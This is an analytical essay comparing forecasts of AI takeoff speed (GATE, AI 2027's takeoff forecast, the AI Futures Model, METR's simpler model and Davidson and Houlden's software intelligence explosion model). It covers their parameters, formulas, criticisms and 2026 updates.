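Once AI can do every task, GATE still calculates output, consumption, capital, the stock of chips and the efficiency of hardware and software. Before full automation, only people can do some of the work, and the human workforce grows by just 0.25% a year. The main change afterwards is that the planner can buy more labour, in the form of digital workers. Doubling both digital workers and ordinary capital doubles output. Economists call this AK growth. In its simplest form, output is proportional to the capital stock, so a constant rate of investment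 gives a constant rate of growth.

Models of this kind therefore tend to predict that growth levels off at a high rate after full automation instead of continuing to accelerate. Erdil and colleagues say this prediction needs testing in a model where AI also improves other technology. They held A constant partly because, if AI raised it, many settings would produce a singularity and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve. So the plateau in GATE is not good evidence against a singularity, since the model leaves out the mechanism most likely to cause one.

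After full automation, adjustment costs still limit how fast the stock of chips can grow. However rich the world becomes, tripling the stock in a year costs far more per chip than increasing it by half. Research also slows as hardware and software approach their maximum efficiency, and the slowdown begins well before they reach it.

The third limit is heat. Erdil and colleagues cap physical computation at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, roughly what very efficient chips could do with 1% of the energy the Earth receives from the sun. By default, full automation needs a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP, which at maximum software efficiency is 10^30 actual operations. The heat limit is 200 million times higher, so it hardly affects the date of full automation. It matters much later, when computation reaches the cap and software reaches its own maximum. The number of digital workers then stops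 rising, adding more capital brings diminishing returns, and growth falls.

Users can also add a fixed resource such as land, which has zero weight by default. If its weight is above zero, doubling labour and capital less than doubles output, so growth slows sooner.

The model omits a limit that could matter earlier than any of these. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs above 10^28 to 10^31 operations. The 10^30 operations in the calculation above fall within that range, and a run on less efficient software would need more.

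### No duration from AGI to superintelligence

A GATE run gives durations up to full automation, such as the years from 20% of tasks automated to 100%, or from 2025 to 30% growth. In the published results, growth reaches 23% two years after the simulation starts, and the whole automation period lasts roughly a decade. These results are for chosen settings and have no probability distribution around them, and Epoch AI states that they are not its forecasts. The search for the best plan can also fail, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

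Full automation in GATE is also a different milestone from AGI. It is broader because it includes physical tasks, but it means only that AI could do every task, however much computation that takes. In the default settings, a training run of 10^34 FLOP is enough for full automation only if the AI also uses the maximum amount of extra computation when it runs. One digital worker on the hardest task then needs 10^29 effective operations a year, which is 100,000 times the minimum and ten times all the computation available for running AI at the start of the simulation. Further training reduces this requirement until the run reaches 10^36.5 FLOP.

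Beyond that size, training has no effect in the model, because the share of tasks automated can't exceed 100% and a digital worker is by definition worth one human worker. According to the documentation, training compute falls to zero after full automation, although in reality more training could let AI do valuable things no human can. The documentation also says that GATE is likely to predict poorly close to full automation and afterwards.

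This also rules out an indirect estimate made by extending the final growth rates past full automation, which is possible with Davidson's model. In GATE, total effective compute keeps growing after full automation, but the planner uses it to run more workers of human ability, and the largest training run stops growing. The AI Futures Project similarly notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to model the period after full automation of AI R&D well.

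Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch, regards this as a basic flaw. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he writes that GATE makes "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions in takeoff, which amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He names three such questions:

1. How do returns to software research fall as software nears its limits?
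2. How much better do AI systems get at research as developers train them with more computation?
3. Could AI greatly speed up the construction of chip factories, or even bypass the existing supply chain?

The published equations do cover Greenblatt's first point, through Λ, but he is right about the other two. In GATE, research depends on spending and not on the ability of AI, and no amount of AI progress lowers the adjustment costs for chips. He adds that the model sets aside no computation for research experiments, which he thinks use more than either training or useful work. When he ran the online version, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and he suspected that no settings would close the gap. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some of the paper. He also credits GATE with a better account than earlier models of how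 money from automation pays for new chip factories.

Others fault GATE for leaving out things that would slow AI down. The essay *On not feeling the AGI* argues that because the model omits regulatory, legal and social friction, it can't address what to expect if there is no takeoff. Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence. That seems fair for economic growth, where the omissions may partly offset one another. It doesn't help with the speed of progress beyond human ability, because GATE doesn't measure superhuman AI and leaving out economic friction doesn't offset that.

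Potlogea and Ho accept that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, can't happen in GATE. Because the model makes money the input to research, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year.

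## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast: from superhuman coder to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast behind AI 2027 continues past the human level, where GATE's scale of ability ends. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published in April 2025 as a supplement to the AI 2027 story, covers the period from when AI can do all of an AI company's coding to superintelligence. Its median estimate for that period is about a year, with a very wide spread. It assumes that AI reaches the coding milestone in March 2027, as in the story, and it counts only progress from better software.

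### Four milestones

The forecast divides the interval into three gaps between four milestones:

1. A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder, but 30 times as fast. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers.
2. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole research job as well as the best human researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. The main addition is research taste.
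3. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the company's median researcher. The scale is logarithmic, so if the best researcher is worth three median ones, this AI is worth nine of the best.
4. An artificial superintelligence has the same twofold lead at every cognitive task, measured against a whole profession and not one company's staff.

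### From human years to calendar months

The forecast makes two estimates for each gap. One is how long the company's researchers would take to cross it without help from AI, with a fixed staff, fixed hardware and no training run larger than the one that produced the superhuman coder. The other is the progress multiplier at each end of the gap. A multiplier of 5 means one week of software research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The simulation raises the multiplier smoothly from the first value to the second across the gap, and divides each part of the human-only time by the multiplier at that point.

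The table gives medians, with the 10th to 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Gap | Human-only time, years | Progress multiplier | Calendar time, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

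The first gap works out as follows.

1. Humans alone would need four years.
2. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over those four years of work. The interpolation is exponential, so it grows by about 50% with each year of work completed.
3. The first human year of work therefore takes 2.0 calendar months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6.
4. The total is 4.8 months, or 0.40 years.
5. In 15% of runs the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher and the gap takes no time. Including these runs lowers the median to about 0.3 years.

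If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the general formula is:

calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

With the median inputs for the other two gaps, it gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, which match the published medians.

### The model's dates and the story's dates

| Milestone | Model median | Model, 10th to 90th percentile | Story, racing ending |
|---|---|---|---|
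| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | – | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

The model's median takeoff is 13 months, and the 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. The racing ending, in which the leading company doesn't slow down, takes nine months, which is also the sum of the three median gaps. The median of the total is longer than that sum because one very slow gap can make the whole takeoff slow.

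The story isn't a run of the model. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, that the takeoff forecast influenced the relative timing of the story's milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning. Rewriting the story for a takeoff twice as fast or slow would have taken a lot of work, so they made few changes. He and Kokotajlo kept adjusting the forecast after settling the story's dates, which they consider nearly as plausible as their medians.

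### Human-only times that rest on judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at four years for the first gap by imagining what a superhuman coder might lack. If it only needs new training environments that use no more compute than the old ones, they guess two years. If the new environments need much more compute, or if the missing skill is an unsolved scientific problem, they guess about five. They expect years rather than decades because of the past record of AI research, such as the progress in game-playing AI from the Go program AlphaGo to its far more data-efficient successors.

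The 19-year estimate for the second gap is calculated from the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have done the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. Humans alone would then need 5 more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on the logarithmic scale, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years.

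This makes the later gaps very sensitive to one guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work through a case in which the 5 years are 10, well inside the stated range of 1 to 25, and the second gap rises from 19 human years to 60. Applying their formula to the third gap raises it from about 80 human years to 560. If the multipliers stay the same, the last two gaps, from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, together take 23 calendar months instead of 5.

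Lifland calls the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to even know how to ask about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the estimates from his own ideas, and Lifland roughly extrapolated them to later milestones. A December 2025 disclaimer says that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and that this is unavoidable given how little evidence there is.

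Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the first two gaps. Their median for the second was 11.5 human-only years, compared with 19 in the model, but they expected it to take one calendar year instead of 0.3. They evidently thought AI would speed up research far less. Only three forecasters answered that question, so this is a weak check, but it suggests that the multipliers need as much scrutiny as the human-only times.

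### Multipliers built from small surveys

Halving every multiplier would double the time each gap takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation that the simulation does not account for uncertainty in the multipliers.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to run next. The gains therefore come mostly from using compute better, for example by temporarily giving all of it to the most important project, running smaller experiments, and catching bugs before they ruin a run. Multiplying guesses for these effects gives an overall research speedup of 5.8 times, which the forecast rounds down to 5. The same method gives 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher, which the forecast rejects as too high. That result should also reduce confidence in the estimate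 of 5, as the forecast acknowledges.

Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead to estimate the second multiplier. One calculation starts with every researcher working 30 times as fast on the same hardware. Informal polls suggested that a tenfold cut in compute would slow frontier research to 40% of its pace, so they lowered the estimated speed-up from 30 to 7. Adjustments for more workers, better workers and less diversity raise it to 26. The other calculation starts with a survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies and arrives at 24. They found the agreement surprising, but both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, so the two results are only partly independent.

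That factor comes from eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone at the company were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one. Research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher. The last multiplier, 2,000, is a further extrapolation. The argument for going so far above the human range is that differences in taste between people show no sign of shrinking near the top. That is a reason to expect some room for improvement, but eight answers about differences between humans are weak evidence of how much.

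### Returns to research and the length of each doubling

The figures for the first gap also imply a value for the returns to research, r. Here r is the number of times the progress multiplier doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, whereas the research equation uses doublings of software quality. Going from 10 to 15 years of research is about 0.6 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland associate this with a fivefold rise in the multiplier, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If the step takes 10 years instead of 5, r is 2.3.

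Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their r of 4 with Davidson's estimates of 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. They disagree with him mainly about how to measure software progress. Davidson measures how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an old result, then doubles his estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new result. Sometimes no amount would be enough, just as a human chess champion could study for billions of years without catching up with the best chess programs. This is a good argument for a higher r, but it doesn't show that r should be 4.

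The later gaps have lower returns. In the second, research effort grows from 15 to 34 years while the multiplier rises tenfold, so r is about 2.8. In the third, r is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project later gave almost the same values, 2.77 and 1.56, and called its own method crude because it inferred r from the first human-only time.

The value of r determines how quickly the doublings shorten. If each doubling of research produces r doublings of the multiplier, each further doubling of the multiplier takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But research is going twice as fast, so the doubling ratio is:

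b = 2^(1/r − 1)

For the two later values of r, this gives 0.64 and 0.78. The AI Futures Project's overall figure of 0.7, which it also gives as 66%, lies between them. With Davidson's r of 1.2, the ratio would be 0.89, so progress would still accelerate, but much less sharply.

### Hardware held constant

The forecast holds compute for training and experiments constant. This probably makes its median takeoff too slow, since a leading company would keep adding chips during those 13 months.

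Holding compute fixed matters much more for the slow cases. The 90th percentile for the last gap is a million years of human research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is probably too high. They chose it because software progress alone could conceivably slow dramatically before superintelligence. But a company whose software progress had stalled could still use more hardware. The tail beyond 2100 is therefore a poor guide to how long a slow takeoff would last, because it assumes a fixed stock of chips. In the group's next model, compute grows and very slow takeoffs are less likely.

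The very fast cases are also doubtful because the calculation sets no minimum time for training and testing a new system. The 10th percentile for the last gap is 0.01 years, or about four days.

### Criticism of the starting date

Much of the criticism of AI 2027's modelling concerns a separate forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive, which extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast length therefore becomes infinite after ten times the duration of the first doubling, however short the tasks are at the start.

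A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve and that the 10% had no uncertainty attached. Lifland conceded on AXRP that the original version was crude and that the team chose the number because it seemed roughly reasonable. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model well. They still defended using judgement where data are missing, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. According to a May 2025 note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, changes made after an earlier round of feedback had noticeably lengthened Lifland's timelines.

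Lifland also describes a mistake in the arrival forecast, which assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, software improves twice as fast from then on. This ignores how ideas get harder to find. The takeoff forecast avoids the error because its human-only times already include the growing difficulty, and its multiplier compares humans and AI working on the same problems.

None of this directly changes the 13-month estimate, because the takeoff forecast assumes a March 2027 start, but it does make the calendar dates less likely. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 when AI 2027 came out. Titotal's broader complaint, that the model rests more on judgement than on data, applies at least as strongly to the takeoff forecast.

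### Criticism of the time afterwards

*AI 2027 is a bet against Amdahl's law* disputes the takeoff itself. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI gives no help with activities that make up 1% of the work, progress can be at most 100 times as fast, far below a multiplier of 250 or 2,000. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* similarly calls a 2,500-fold speed-up "colossal" and expresses a wish for more detail in AI 2027 about the specific activities in AI research.

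Kokotajlo and Lifland have two answers. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does every part of the job better than the best human, so no part is left for people to do slowly. AI can also make progress faster without speeding up every step. If it chooses experiments three times as valuable, research advances three times as fast even if each experiment takes as long as before. In the discussion under the Amdahl's law post, its author accepted that the objection came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones. The remaining disagreement was over the human-only times, which could be too short if AI research requires a broader range of skills than the forecast allows for. Limited compute for experiments also remains a problem, and the claim that better taste can make up for it depends on the extrapolation from those eight survey answers.

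Another commenter thought the step from AI research to all other cognitive tasks was too important to be argued so briefly. One of the forecast's two authors agreed that they hadn't justified it thoroughly and said they hadn't got around to it. The author replied that planning and persistence should carry over from research to other work, and that an AI able to learn from very little data could quickly pick up whatever knowledge it lacked.

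In the model, a much larger last gap would add only a few months. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the last gap is 1.5 times the size of the one before it. If it is three times the size, their formula raises the human-only time from about 80 years to 350, but with multipliers of 250 to 2,000, the calendar time rises only from under two months to about seven. Those multipliers are for the speed of software research, though. If mastering other fields requires data that AI has to collect from the physical world, the last gap could take much longer.

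## The AI Futures Model: a slower median and a wide spread

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 forecast with the AI Futures Model, a single simulation that runs from present-day AI to superintelligence. Its median takeoff is longer than the old forecast's 13 months, mainly because it uses a new method to estimate whether AI research would accelerate. The new model also lets the developer's stock of chips grow, which makes very long takeoffs less likely than in the old forecast.

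### Three stages

Stage 1 ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. In the AI Futures Project's thought experiment, a present-day company gives the AI 5% of its computing power. The AI qualifies if the company could then progress as fast without human coders as it would with them but without the AI. The superhuman coder of AI 2027 was a stricter standard because it required thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers.

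The December version estimates when this milestone will arrive by extrapolating the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The modellers guess what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder. They allow for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's own contribution to research, and for the possibility that each doubling of task length is easier than the last.

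In stage 2, AI acquires research taste. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the taste of the company's best researcher and makes all its human researchers obsolete. AI 2027 used the same name for a more demanding milestone that included those thirtyfold advantages. Stage 2 is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, if its taste improves quickly, or if faster coding helps a lot despite the limited compute for experiments.

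Stage 3 covers everything after that, up to the limits of intelligence. Two of its milestones concern general ability:

- A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the leading specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. In the model, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources.
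- An ASI could do the same jobs with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's over the median professional, which here means the median person if everyone who took the SAT (an American university entrance exam) had trained for the job. Without this adjustment, the bar would depend on how large and how skilled each profession happens to be.

The model simulates research ability in some detail and then converts it into general ability. The AI Futures Project calls that conversion very rough, and every estimate of the time to ASI depends on it.

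### Whether taste alone can accelerate progress

In the fastest simulated takeoffs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, even with no new chips and no further gains in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Coding matters less and less because the company has more than enough of it but too little compute for experiments.

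Three quantities determine whether the doublings shorten:

1. How much more valuable a top researcher's chosen experiments are than a median researcher's.
2. How quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows.
3. How quickly ideas get harder to find.

Lifland originally estimated that the best human researcher's experiments are 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. The model extrapolates beyond the human range by assuming that each equal step in taste multiplies an experiment's value by the same factor. A superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above the median researcher as the best human is, so its experiments would be 3.7³, or about 50, times as valuable as the median researcher's. Researchers cannot check this figure against human data because it is so far outside the human range.

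The AI Futures Project gives the median doubling ratio as 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1). A short derivation explains the formula. Suppose the value of AI's experiments grows in proportion to S^p, where S is software efficiency, while each further percentage gain in software takes work that grows in proportion to S^q. The first two quantities determine p and the third determines q. With coding and hardware fixed:

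growth rate of S = k × S^(p−q)

where k is a constant. Doubling the value of the experiments requires S to grow by a factor of 2^(1/p). Over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^((p−q)/p), so the next doubling of value takes this many times as long:

b = 2^(q/p − 1)

With p at 0.248 and q at 0.315, four doublings of software efficiency roughly double the value of AI's experiments, but they also make further gains about 2.4 times as hard. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the last. The slowdown is only about 5% per doubling of software efficiency, so the median case is closer to steady exponential growth than the 20% figure makes it seem.

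This is the AI 2027 formula for the doubling ratio with r equal to p/q, or 0.79, compared with 1.56 and 2.77 in the old model. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the drop to the second quantity. AI 2027 derived the pace at which taste improved from a guess about how long humans alone would need to reach one milestone. The new estimate uses historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. This is an improvement, but it assumes research taste will behave like the skills for which such data exist.

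The median is also close to the threshold. With q unchanged, the doublings would stop lengthening if p were only 27% higher, so it isn't surprising that 38% of simulations accelerate through taste alone. In 17% of simulations the ratio is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as AI 2027. At the median q, reaching 0.7 requires a p about 2.6 times the median.

### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

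Lifland's probabilities for the time from Automated Coder to ASI are easier to compare when divided into separate intervals:

| Time from Automated Coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The model's median is therefore more than three years, while Lifland's own is less than three. Most of his adjustment goes into the middle row, because the model leaves out the automation of chips and the wider economy, which takes longer to have an effect than software does. He thinks this automation could still make a substantial difference within a year.

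He also expects developers with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the model doesn't allow for. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model should make takeoff slower on average, but he finds the reasons to expect a faster takeoff stronger. The size of his adjustment depends on his judgement about processes the model omits. Someone who accepted GATE's steep costs for expanding the chip supply quickly would make a smaller adjustment.

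Comparing the new model with AI 2027 requires measuring takeoff from the superhuman coder instead of the weaker Automated Coder. From the superhuman coder, the new model gives a 38% chance of reaching ASI at least as fast as the old median of about a year. (This is separate from the 38% of runs in which taste alone accelerates progress.) From the Automated Coder, the chance of reaching ASI within a year is 26%.

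Because compute grows, the new model's results are also less split between very fast and extremely slow takeoffs. The AI Futures Project thinks the model still underestimates the probability of takeoffs of under ten years, again because it omits AI's effect on hardware production.

Short takeoffs also tend to go with early arrival. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a doubling ratio below AI 2027's, about twice the share in all simulations. This link comes partly from the modellers' assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival does make a short takeoff more likely. He points out that if the milestones come late, developers will by then have accumulated enormous amounts of compute, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

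### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa criticised the model's complexity in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and one of them sets whether each doubling of AI's task length is easier or harder than the last. Changing that parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects task length is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate it well.

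His alternative has eight parameters. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, human labour becomes 1/(1−f) times as productive, the lower end of Davidson's range. Software efficiency S then grows according to:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

This is the research equation with a separate term for compute. L is human labour, C is compute, and the exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes. Kwa puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and in his median run it passes 99% in 2032.

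Kwa's model covers the arrival of automated research but not the takeoff afterwards. It has no separate variable for research taste, and f approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa notes that if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model predicts. His results therefore can't confirm or refute Lifland's 26% and 43%. They suggest that AI could become very powerful even without acceleration from superhuman taste, because research output in most of his simulations still grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

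The sensitivity Kwa identified also affects dates more than durations. After the Automated Coder arrives, task length no longer directly affects the AI Futures Model's results. It can still affect them indirectly, because a later arrival means the developer starts its takeoff with more chips.

Kwa and Lifland disagree about how labour and compute combine. In Kwa's equation, more compute can make up for scarce labour without limit. Kwa reports Lifland's objection that infinite compute would then produce infinite progress with a fixed staff, which Lifland found implausible. The AI Futures Model therefore makes labour and compute slightly harder to substitute for each other. Kwa finds the implication less implausible and thinks the choice makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period.

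On task length, the AI Futures Project soon moved towards Kwa's position. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the old method and gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, which is the kind of measure Kwa had recommended. In Kokotajlo's simplest version, uplift is 2 today, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. This method depends less on guesses about the shape of the trend, but present-day uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic employees' own estimates averaged about 4.

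### The updates of April and August 2026

The forecasters' median dates moved a good deal during 2026, and their takeoff durations much less:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median for Automated Coder | Changes affecting takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Kokotajlo's slightly faster |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Slower from training time, faster from Lifland's new taste estimates |

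The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April changes mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he required of an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one. The medians for TED-AI and the Automated Coder both moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between them hardly changed.

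The August update revised the takeoff model. Earlier versions treated a software improvement as useful immediately, but the new version simulates the training run that a developer needs before a better algorithm produces a better AI. Lifland and colleagues report that this change makes very fast takeoffs less likely and slows takeoff somewhat in general.

Lifland revised his estimates the other way because of a forthcoming evaluation of AI research taste. He raised the value of a top researcher from 3.7 times a median one to 4, and the rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. With the rest of the December median case unchanged, p rises by about 16% and the doubling ratio falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo, his co-author on the model, estimates 4 and 3, which would bring the ratio to about 0.9. By this rough calculation, progress slows slightly under Lifland's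 estimates and accelerates slightly under Kokotajlo's.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, also adjusted the model's times from Automated Coder to TED-AI by hand. To represent automated chip production, he capped the time in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of simulations, in case the research cycle contains unmodelled slow steps. These adjustments are crude, but they show how much the tails depend on factors outside the equations.

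The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown.

### A surprise in November

The model then failed to predict a large change in the pace of research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's AI progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI's own help. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was multiplying the overall pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the model's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

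The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because that pattern implies slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

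These are arrival dates, but the same filter probably also shortens the simulated takeoffs. It selects runs in which automation has unusually large effects early on, and in the December model such runs also tended to accelerate more sharply later. This inference is only as strong as the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, which Kokotajlo had questioned.

A miss at odds of 25 to 1 is a reason to distrust the model's stated spread, though the observation behind it is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam disagrees on a more basic point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that internal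 data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than these forecasts assume. If he is right, AI's contribution to research could grow more slowly than benchmark scores suggest.

Tadepalli (2026) raises the objection most relevant to takeoff in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He thinks extra compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. He also points out that the AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its report gives them no reason to revise their estimates of how long the rest would take.

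## Software intelligence explosion models: years of progress compressed into months

The AI Futures Model lets a developer's stock of chips grow throughout the takeoff. Another group of models keeps hardware fixed once AI has automated AI research, and calculates how much faster software would then improve. In the most detailed of these, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a single year would probably contain more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace, but probably fewer than ten.

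### The start milestone

The simulation begins when a company deploys ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). Davidson and Houlden define this as AI that can replace each of the company's researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore grows 900-fold, so a company with 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 900,000. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the hardware used to train such a system could run the equivalent of about a million researchers.

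Chan and colleagues estimate a larger workforce with a different method. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one benchmark AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

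ASARA is close to AI 2027's superhuman coder. Davidson and Houlden accept that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If ASARA were defined as a weaker system, the explosion would start slowly, and the model would leave out the hardware growth that would speed it up in the meantime. If it were defined as a much stronger one, much of the explosion would be over before the simulation began. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or legal risks.

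### The inputs

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers duplicate work and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic calculation, thinking 30 times as fast makes software progress 5.5 times as fast, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 2.8, for a total of about 15. In a survey, five AI researchers' answers implied a speed-up of about 10 when they were asked for the total directly and 28 when they were asked about each source separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all three figures. One reason for caution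 is that weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements by the time ASARA arrives.

The second input, r, starts at 1.2 in the median case, so progress accelerates at first. This figure comes from an estimate for computer vision and a series of adjustments, several of them guesses. The model then lowers r by the same amount with every doubling of software, until r reaches zero at the limit.

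The distance to that limit is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two parts. They put a human's lifetime of learning at about 10^24 operations and suppose that training ASARA takes 10^28, so matching human efficiency would be a gain of 4 OOMs, with a range of 2 to 6. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people. Training on far more data relative to the size of the system might multiply efficiency by 10 to 100,000, better teaching material by 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100. With some smaller items, these gains total 4 to 14 OOMs, but they lower the upper end to 10 in case they have counted some gains twice. Adding the two parts gives 6 to 16 OOMs. Because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, each OOM counts as one year of progress.

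No historical gain is comparable. Davidson and Houlden cite a gain of 2 OOMs over three years in the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2, and know of none much larger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says a software explosion starting with GPT-6 could produce a 100,000-fold gain, or 5 OOMs, which is just below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

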